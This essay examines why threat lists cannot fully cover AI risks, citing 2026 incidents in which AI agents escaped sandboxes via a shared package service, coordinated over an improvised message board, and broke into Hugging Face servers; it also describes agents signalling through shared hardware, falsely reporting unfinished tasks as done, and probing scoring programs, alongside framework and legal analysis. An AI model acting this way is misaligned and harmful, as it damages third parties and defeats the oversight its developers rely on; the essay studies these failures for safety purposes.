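In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to such a laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of the ingredients for a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. People still had to keep the laboratory running, but with an average of 6,000 mixtures a round, they could hardly have considered each one carefully. Their presence is therefore weak protection against a harmful instruction that looks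 like the others.

Automation also weakens the argument that nobody can predict function from sequence. A model that can make and test its own designs could find a harmful property by trial and error, without a theory that predicts it, as the circuit-building algorithm found its radio. The National Academies list better automated laboratories among developments that could make designs easier to build and test.

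Such a laboratory is a convenient place to enforce a limit, because every instruction passes through its machines. Under the new US policy, a desktop machine that makes DNA must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, apart from some limited offline use. Restricting the machine's ingredients would be much less effective, because harmless and dangerous DNA are made of the same four bases. Like the supplier's screening software, the machine's can fail to recognise new agents.

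### Which design tools pass

Outcome classes for these tools aren't hard to write. "A toxin poisons people" and "an infection spreads" cover every sequence that could cause either, which is why the test uses outcomes. Finding a limit is harder. A switch in a tank detects a high level whatever caused it, but a DNA supplier has to decide from the sequence, before anyone has been harmed, whether an order belongs to one of these classes.

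A supplier can check an order against a list of known agents, and the repaired software suggests this also works for many redesigned versions. A new agent has no entry on the list, so the classes remain open-ended. The biological risk tiers that AI developers set for their own models don't help a supplier recognise a new agent either.

| Deployment | Closed | Open | What must stay true |
|---|---|---|---|
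| Protein design tool whose output nobody makes | Physical harm from its designs | Wasted effort | The files stay out of any laboratory |
| Protein design tool and a supplier that screens orders: known agents | Listed sequences from that supplier, up to the software's error rate | Redesigned versions that the software misses | The supplier screens every order and updates its software, and the customer has no other source |
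| The same: new agents | None by screening | Toxins and infections that resemble nothing on the list | (no limit to maintain) |
| Drug-design tool | None by DNA screening | Toxic compounds, known or new | Any limit has to come from controls on chemicals and equipment |
| Design tool linked to an automated laboratory | Listed sequences, up to the error rate, and anything the machines cannot make | New agents, including any the system finds by experiment | Every job passes through the screening software, which the system cannot change, and nobody adds equipment without a new review |

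## Coding agents with network access

A coding agent's commands take effect as soon as a computer runs them, whereas a DNA supplier can check an order before anything physical happens. If the computer is online, the commands may affect a machine on another continent. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to have no internet access broke into another company's servers.

### From an instruction to the next command

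Suppose a developer types "the sales report shows the wrong totals, please fix it". An ordinary program called a harness sends this instruction to the model, along with a description of the tools the model may use. The model replies with a command, such as a search of the project's files for the word "total". The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text the model has already seen, and the model uses this longer text to write its next command. Over several rounds, it might open a file, change a line, run the tests, find that a software package is missing, and install it. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out.

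Nobody can list all of a coding agent's possible sessions in advance. Even with only five sensible commands at each step, ten steps would allow 5^10, or nearly 10 million, sequences. Whatever a command returns, such as a comment in a file, an error message or a web page, also becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next command, so whoever wrote it has some influence over the agent.

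An agent can also lose its owner's instructions during a session, so a rule typed at the start is not an enforced limit. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can read only so much text at once, so the harness may replace older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out "ask me before you delete anything", the agent carries on without that rule. The paper cites real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after losing an instruction this way.

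### What a few tools can reach

A coding agent may have only four tools, which read a file, edit a file, run a command and fetch something from the web. But the command tool can run any program on the computer, including programs the agent has just written. Developers' computers also tend to hold saved passwords and keys. An agent working under the developer's account can often use them, and its requests to the company's servers then look like the developer's own.

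With network access, the agent can also affect systems that belong to other people. If it publishes a new version of a software package, computers at firms that have never heard of the agent may download and run that version. The agent can also reach people directly, and many more of them than the greenhouse program, which could mislead only one gardener. It can email anyone with an inbox or propose a code change that a tired colleague approves.

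Agents sometimes use network access for no obvious purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI described some low-severity cases that a new monitoring system had missed. In one, an agent noticed that a resource had disappeared and started logging in to other machines in its owner's part of the network. It also tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. OpenAI could see no good reason for this behavior.

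### A package service with two sides

The break-in of July 2026 began as a test in which OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no direct connection to the internet.

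The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that supplied packages from outside. This in effect treated the service as part of the barrier between the agents and the outside. But the service was connected to both sides, so it was also a channel between them.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the service in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and staff then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July.

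Agents were online again early on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July while following up an alert about something else. It told the public the next day.

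METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated independently. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks. METR thought they were mainly trying to figure out how the test's scoring program worked. On either account, the agents did serious harm to a third party while pursuing a good score.

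The completeness test would have raised a warning here. The agents were connected to the package service, which was connected to the internet. The accurate entry under "What must stay true" would have been "the service has no flaw that the agents can find", and the agents were taking a test of how well they find flaws. As with KataGo, the first repair blocked only the known routes, and the agents soon found another.

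### Tasks that nobody had solved

The agents were much more likely to act outside their permitted limits on some tasks than on others. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

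The test's creators had suggested that some of the unsolved tasks were impossible, though an unsolved task may just be difficult. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and the model rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let the agents work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the message board.

People who write threat lists can look for impossible tasks, which are also common in ordinary work. For example, a developer might ask for a report that depends on a deleted file. An owner could reduce the danger by limiting how long the agent works or by making it easy for the agent to report failure. Neither measure would rule out a class of outcomes, because an agent can also do harm on an easy task.

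OpenAI argues that its commercial products are much safer than the research setup. In preliminary experiments, the harness and standing instructions from its coding product cut the agents' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by a factor of more than 100. It also found that a second model, which customers can use to review risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results come from the company itself and concern an incident it already understood. They suggest that such attacks would be much rarer in ordinary use, but they don't establish a limit on what an agent could do if it did attack.

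### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. According to Anadolu Agency (July 2026), one of the models released a malicious package that ran on 15 systems. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that Anthropic's Claude also took unintended actions against some US government websites.

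In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that number yet, and it depends on what counts as an incident. But Anthropic's disclosure alone shows that the problem wasn't limited to one company's package service.

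### The same network, growing richer

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well advanced AI models can attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range imitates a company's network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over completely. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute let each model use up to 10 million tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. A 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

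The models changed between these attempts, but the network and its rules did not. In 2024, someone listing threats to that network could reasonably have assumed that no agent would get past the first few machines, but less than two years later that assumption was wrong.

The ranges are easier than many real networks because no staff defended them and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. On a second range, which imitates an industrial control system, the best models in the same study averaged fewer than 1.5 of 7 steps. A well-defended company therefore can't use the scores to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, though they show which way the risk is moving.

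### What the published lists cover

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list includes misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, insecure communication between agents, and rogue agents. The Hugging Face attack seven months later fits all four of these categories.

So the list had the right categories, but "rogue agents" is almost as broad as the entry "something bad happens". The other entries name weaknesses and suggest precautions, but readers cannot tell from a published list whether a particular company's package service is secure. A top ten also omits lower-ranked threats.

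MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used, or researchers have demonstrated, against AI systems. It is more detailed than OWASP's list and grows as people report new techniques, but it can include a technique only after somebody has thought of it. It also describes attacks on AI systems, whereas in July the AI system was the attacker and no human adversary was involved.

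Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are another kind of list, because developers can check only the threats that somebody has turned into a test. Li and colleagues compared 40 safety benchmarks for agents, published between 2023 and 2026, against ten categories of risk, including harmful requests from users, instructions hidden in data, tool errors, risks from several agents working together, and loss of human control. They found that the benchmarks together covered a broad range of risks, but that individual benchmarks often tested risks less deeply than the number of categories they covered suggested. Most of the effort went into testing pressure from outside, such as malicious users, rather than risks that arise within the agent, and Li and colleagues describe robustness as "effectively unbenchmarked".

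They also ran twelve models through four of the benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. Four random rankings would average about 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement.

The result is less serious than it sounds, because the four benchmarks covered three different risks, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still obey instructions hidden in a web page. But it does mean that a developer can't use a good score on one benchmark as evidence about the threats covered by another.

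### Hazards without an attacker

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested agents on hazards that can arise without anyone meaning harm, whereas security lists usually start from someone who does. The agents did everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. In one task, the user wants a payment app's password changed to one they have chosen, and a friend emails to suggest a different password.

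Each task had up to four hazards planted around it. The first is someone other than the user asking for a change to the task. The second is a record containing an instruction aimed at whoever reads it. The third is text inviting the agent to change something in an app that the task doesn't involve. The fourth is an error that leaves it unclear whether an action worked, so an agent that retries may send a payment twice.

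Across 16 models, the average pass rate was 69.5% without the hazards and 31.3% with all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. The strongest models fell furthest in percentage points, as Lia and Dipta stress, but Fable 5.1 lost a smaller share of its original pass rate (42%) than the average (55%). Other strong models did worse than Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, passed 93% of tasks on a single try without the hazards, but only 44% with all of them, even counting the best of four tries.

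The most damaging hazard for the strongest group was a request from someone else, which made these models fail 55% of the tasks they had previously passed. Such a request can come from a real friend or colleague, so a filter that looks for attackers may not block it. The share of runs in which an agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, or called an unfinished task a success, also rose from 27.4% to 61.4%, so an owner who checks only the agents' reports would miss much of the damage.

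The researchers put the hazards where the agents would encounter them, so the figures don't show how often an agent fails in normal use. An agent can also do less damage with office software than with a command line. But the hazards are ordinary enough that a coding agent with access to email and shared files would probably encounter all four.

### Familiar weaknesses in new combinations

OpenAI's report offers an argument for listing threats. It says that attacks by groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". The old precautions still matter, such as giving each program only the access it needs, separating systems and checking identities properly. Most of the individual weaknesses that agents exploit are of types security staff already know.

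Fixing listed weaknesses also removes a larger share of attack routes than of weaknesses. Suppose a network has 30 weaknesses, none serious alone, and an attack needs a particular combination of five. There are 142,506 ways to choose five from 30. If staff find and fix half the weaknesses, only 3,003 of those combinations remain, a reduction of about 98%.

The same report also gives the opposing argument, that agents can combine weaknesses, passwords and permissions into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". A reviewer who scores the 30 weaknesses one at a time would rate each as minor and never look at a combination. Lia and Dipta's method has a separate category for failures that appear only when several hazards occur together. Staff also can't fix a weakness they don't know about, and the agents in July used previously unknown flaws.

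Combinations are even more dangerous when agents share information. Suppose a network has two independent barriers, each of which stops 99.9% of attempts. If 1,200 agents each make one attempt without sharing what they learn, an agent has to get past both barriers alone. The chance that any of them succeeds is about 1,200 × 0.001², or 0.12%.

If the agents share a message board, one that gets past the first barrier can post its method for the others. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 gets past it is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. All 1,200 can then try the second barrier, where the chance is again about 70%. The group's chance of getting through both is therefore about 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which is roughly 400 times the chance without the board. A threat list that considered one agent at a time would include both barriers but greatly underestimate the risk.

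OpenAI's answer is to use several independent controls for each purpose, so that a group of agents has to defeat all of them. The arithmetic supports this only if the agents can't share what they learn. Communication between agents is therefore a channel that belongs in the threat list, even if the messages stay internal.

The weight of the argument seems to me to depend on what people expect from a list.

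 A list is a good guide to what staff should fix first, and poor evidence that nothing is left to find.

### Narrower connections

An owner can limit what an agent can reach without changing its abilities. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default settings of Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex can change files only in the project folder, but it can read most files on the computer because ordinary programming tools depend on files stored in many places. Its commands have no network access unless the user allows it.

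The risk of each setting depends on the others. Some of the files that Codex can read may contain passwords, which is tolerable while it has no way to send them anywhere. A user who turns on the network so that Codex can download a package also makes it possible for Codex to send out those passwords. OpenAI acknowledges that harm is possible even with the network off, since the agent could leave harmful code in a file that another program on the owner's computer later runs outside the sandbox, where the sandbox can't block it.

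A common compromise is to let the agent contact only a few fixed destinations, because an agent that can't download packages is often useless. This blocks direct contact with every other site. But each destination has its own channels, and the agent's effective option space includes whatever it can get the destination to do. The package service was one such destination. A short list is easier to review than the whole internet, but the review has to cover what each destination connects to.

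An agent with read-only access, which can read live web pages but not post to them, can still pick up hidden instructions. Each request it makes also sends out information, because the request shows the site which page the agent asked for. A stored copy of the web with no connection to the real sites removes that outgoing path, but the hidden instructions remain unless somebody deletes them from the copy.

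The right setting depends on the job. After the July attack, OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Such a review is slow, but it amounts to writing a separate list of threats for each deployment.

### Training without the live internet

Another escape occurred on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI model in training used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. In response to the escape, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* that month described a stronger precaution, an "offline world" in which models learn to browse and use applications on stored copies of web pages.

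During and after the pause, OpenAI set its own agents to look for ways out. They used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would have detected.

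The agents found ways out of the virtual machines meant to confine them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they also found a way to signal one another through their shared processor hardware. Like the evolved circuit that picked up radio waves, they used a physical side effect that nobody intended as a channel. An agent can find such effects even on conventional chips, because it can write a program, measure what happens and try again.

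OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, but nobody can state a failure rate for software isolation the way a plant's owner can for a tank's shut-off valve. Engineers can measure how fast a valve's parts wear out, whereas a software flaw is either there or not, and an agent that has found one can use it every time.

Physically disconnecting the computers would avoid this problem, but it would make research harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that, according to former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, research teams would practically have to move into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's arrangement does not go this far. TechCentral.ie reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and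 testing need outside connections.

OpenAI set out its overall position on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI says that frontier models should be trained without live internet access, and that the Hugging Face attack showed that developers can't rely on sandboxes alone. It combines isolation with monitoring, training for better behaviour, and a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

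Being able to stop agents quickly helps only once somebody gives the order. After the June alert, staff decided not to stop the test. In July, eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to their discovery. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the company designed this monitoring after it knew what to look for.

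The position also covers training, which is only one stage of an agent's development and use. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's messages and code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring. Customers who buy a coding agent often want it to have internet access too.

### Which arrangements pass

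Physically disconnecting the agent from networks rules out the classes of outcome that require it to reach another system itself, but not harm from code that people later copy off the machine and run. Every other arrangement depends on software that the agent may be able to defeat, so the outcomes listed under "Closed" in those rows are ruled out only while the conditions beside them hold.

| Deployment | Closed | Open | What must stay true |
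|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a physically disconnected computer | Direct effects on outside systems | Lost files, harmful code that people later run elsewhere | Nobody adds a cable, a wireless link or a shared service, and the computer has no usable radio |
| Agent in a software sandbox with no network | Direct uploads and attacks on other systems | Damage inside the sandbox, harm when other programs run its files | The sandbox has no flaw the agent can find, and no supporting service leads outside |
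| Agent with a stored copy of the web | The same | The same, and hidden instructions in the copy | The same, and the copy has no connection to live sites |
| Agent with read-only access to live sites | Posts and changes on those sites | Leaks through its requests, hidden instructions | The sites change nothing in response to a read request, and a filter the agent cannot alter blocks all others |
| Agent with a few fixed destinations | Direct contact with other sites | Anything the agent can get those destinations to do | The filter holds, and somebody reviews each destination's own connections |
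| Agent with an open network and saved passwords | None known | Attacks on other people's systems, leaks, spending, deception, anything else the network can reach | (no limit to maintain) |

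## What safety frameworks assume about threat lists

The companies that build the most capable coding agents publish safety frameworks, which state the dangers each company watches for and how it will respond. These frameworks mostly rely on lists of threats, although nobody can write a complete list for an agent on an open network.

### From a category to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the usual steps. It begins with a risk category, such as biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI then writes a threat model for that category, such as a person with only basic technical training using an AI model to make a known biological agent. OpenAI uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious. In this example, an AI model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools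 available in 2021 could provide.

Next, OpenAI tests whether a model has reached the threshold. Its biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to the weapon's release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches the threshold.

Most of the tests are automatic, and a model that reaches a preset score may have crossed the threshold. A committee of senior staff can then ask for slower checks, such as trials by outside experts, before it advises the company's leadership. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get better results from it.

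If nobody thinks of a threat at the first step, OpenAI never writes a threat model for it, so it gets no threshold, test or safeguard. A model could pass every test while posing that threat.

### Commitments with an "if"

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the name "if-then commitments" to a type of promise by AI developers. The developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections will be in place, and that the model will be delayed if they aren't ready. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does.

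The developer has to write the "if" in advance. Otherwise, staff would have to decide whether a new capability matters just when a pause would cost the company most. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* also described setting risk thresholds beforehand and attaching specific measures to each. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine developers' policies contain capability thresholds and twelve contain protections for released models, so the other three have protections without that kind of "if".

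OpenAI's framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached this threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra, as the framework required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

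The commitment changed what OpenAI did, but it did not fully specify the safeguards required. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. It apparently had not done so, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as time to work out further protections. A company that specifies the safeguards during a pause also decides when the pause can end.

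### What qualifies for the list

OpenAI tracks a capability under the Preparedness Framework only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. It is plausible, meaning that somebody can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the capability with a test that closely tracks the danger.
3. The harm would be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
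4. The harm is new, in that existing tools could not cause it on that scale, at that cost or in those hands.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right afterwards.

The first two criteria exclude any threat that nobody has imagined, since people can't describe a path to it or build a test for it. They are still reasonable for deciding where to focus, because a company that tracked every conceivable danger would have thousands of thresholds and no way to tell whether a model had crossed most of them.

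Three categories met OpenAI's criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI put five more on a second list for further study, including a model's ability to undermine its safeguards and its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The second list helps with threats that people can't yet measure, but only if they can describe them.

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not see its new measures as only a reaction to the July attack. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face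 breach*.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version by early December, and it is unclear who has been maintaining the old one. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### A second list from the same company

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, accompanies the Preparedness Framework and explains how the company meets its legal duties. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its four categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

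The governance framework and the Preparedness Framework list different threats. A campaign to swing an election with AI-written messages falls under harmful manipulation in the governance framework, but the Preparedness Framework leaves out persuasion because it doesn't meet that framework's criteria. An incident that caused $2 billion of damage would be large enough for the governance framework but about a hundred times too small for the Preparedness Framework. Either list could be complete under its own definition of harm.

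OpenAI's governance framework divides three of its categories into tiers with examples. In the lowest tier for loss of control, a model can finish complex tasks but is less able than an expert, and it deceives people only under heavy prompting. In the second tier, it matches an expert and can reliably evade detection, even by a monitor that reads its reasoning. In the third, it outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI expects to handle mainly by monitoring models after release.

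### Broad categories and usable triggers

OpenAI defines "loss of control" to include a model evading its developer's controls, and theft and similar crimes that a model commits on its own. This definition is broad enough to cover the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, and the category was on the company's list two months before the attack.

But staff could not have used the category to decide what to do on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. The tiers describe what a model can do in general, and the framework doesn't specify an action for each tier. Two employees could have agreed that the alert concerned loss of control and still disagreed about whether to stop the test.

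The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is much more specific, and in August it required OpenAI to halt. It could not have helped in July because OpenAI had not classified either of the models in the attack as Critical. Axios reports that Astra was not involved.

Suppose OpenAI had written the trigger "an agent in a closed test contacts the internet". That is specific enough to act on, and it would have applied by 26 May if anyone had been able to detect the contact. But it is easy to write with hindsight, and it would miss an agent that has permission to send email and uses it to defraud somebody. An outcome-based trigger, such as "an agent changes something on a computer we don't own", would cover more routes but still miss the fraud. A broader one, such as "an agent harms an outsider", would also cover the fraud, but nobody could apply it until the harm had happened.

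Better categories might not have been enough. The *Preparedness Framework* had warned in April 2025 that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage all its other risks. It required protection against misaligned models for "large-scale internal deployment", but it is unclear whether a safety test counts as deployment. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and major training runs. According to The Next Web, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated it.

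*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* identifies a similar gap across the industry, where developers' frameworks focus more on what a model can do or is inclined to do than on what a particular setup allows it to do. The package service that the agents used in July was part of the setup, so a threat list based only on the model's abilities would leave out that channel.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

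Anthropic was an early user of if-then commitments. Axios notes that it previously promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safety measures. It replaced that policy in February 2026, and *Semafor* reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published risk reports. These can cover threats discovered after a threshold was written, but a company can publish a worrying report without pausing.

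Google DeepMind's framework has the widest set of categories of those that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation, AI research and instrumental reasoning, which here means a model's ability to work out how to get round human control. However, the framework often leaves the company free to choose, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". An extra category is less useful if the company doesn't have to act when a model falls into it.

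### Listed risks and foreseeable ones in the law

European and Californian rules combine named threats with a more general duty to look ahead.

| Rule | What it names | What it requires beyond the named threats |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The same four categories as OpenAI's governance framework | A process for identifying other large-scale risks |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Developers must identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, including those from foreseeable misuse |
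| California's SB 53 | Help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, and escape from human control | Developers must publish a framework and report certain incidents |

The Code of Practice comes closest to dealing with an incomplete list. Developers who sign it have to consider the four named risks, then use what they know about the model and similar ones to list others from broad areas such as public health, public security and fundamental rights. This could catch a threat the Code doesn't name, but only if the developer thinks of it. The public *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI also uses as its summary for the Code, mentions expert consultation and structured processes for identifying risks, but it names no risk beyond the original four.

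SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through one of the kinds of conduct it lists. The attack on Hugging Face was an unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of those kinds, but it doesn't seem to have come close to that scale. A company could therefore follow the law carefully and still treat a smaller incident that gives early warning as outside its main concern.

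What counts as "foreseeable" also changes over time. After the July attack, every developer can foresee agents escaping through a supporting service, so this risk is much harder to leave off a list. California went further in its November lawsuit, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive had called it "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

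Both descriptions could be right. OpenAI's own list included this type of outcome, an agent breaking into somebody else's computers. The route, with hundreds of agents sharing notes through a package service, would have been far harder to predict. If courts ask only whether the type of outcome was foreseeable, developers will have good reason to list outcomes and look for ways to limit them. A test that required the exact route to be foreseeable could excuse developers for almost any new attack.

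### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, where 10% meant that it barely acknowledged the subject and 50% meant that it took a structured approach with important gaps.

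Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding previously unidentified risks. Amazon and G42 suggested that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for discovering a new category of risk. Copying competitors could therefore roughly triple the typical company's overall score but would do almost nothing to solve this problem.

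The companies also described the known risks in little detail. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways, and no company published the probability and severity of its scenarios. Most did not explain why they left out certain categories, so outsiders can't tell whether a company considered a threat and dismissed it or never thought of it.

These grades measure documents, so a company with strong private practices and a short framework would score badly. Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended testing in 2022, but the researchers gave no credit for work that wasn't in the framework. They also checked only whether a commitment existed, not how well it would work. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The grade for Anthropic applies to the May 2025 policy, before the rewrite. Still, the near-zero scores for unknown risks are so uniform that disagreements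 over grading probably don't explain them.

### Thresholds without a probability

Other safety-critical industries usually state how much risk they will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely. If airlines flew 100 million hours a year, that would allow one such failure every ten years. UK regulators consider a risk of death from a nuclear plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

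AI safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds rather than limits on the probability of failure. A threshold such as "the model can help a novice make a known biological agent" doesn't include how many people would try, how many would succeed or how many deaths would be acceptable. Nobody can therefore check a list of capabilities the way an engineer can check a list of failures, by adding up their probabilities and comparing the total with a limit, with some room left for unlisted failures.

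The paper also warns that catalogues of AI risks can look more complete than they are when little data supports them. Databases of past incidents don't fully correct this. Many rely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent the incidents that attract the most attention.

### What an incomplete list can still do

The main reply is that an incomplete list can still be worth having. A rule that stops novices from getting help with a known virus prevents harm even if somebody later discovers a different danger. OpenAI's pause over Astra came from a threshold it had written at least 16 months earlier. The company would have had no threshold if it had waited until it could list every cyber threat.

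A written list also lets outsiders check whether a developer keeps its promises. SaferAI could grade the frameworks only because the companies had published them. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, according to SaferAI's grading study. The threat of a fine may also give companies a reason to write vaguely, unless regulators require precision. A company can hardly break a statement like "we may consider further measures", whereas everyone could recognise a breach of "we will pause if an agent contacts the internet".

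CBS News reports that California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. Neither claim requires a list of AI threats. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices in question. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. The case has not been decided, but it suggests that accountability can come from general law as well as a company's own commitments.

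### Arguments for safety

With a capability threshold, work continues until somebody shows that a model is dangerous. A safety case instead requires the developer to show, with a structured argument and evidence, that the risk is acceptable, so a missing test counts against going ahead.

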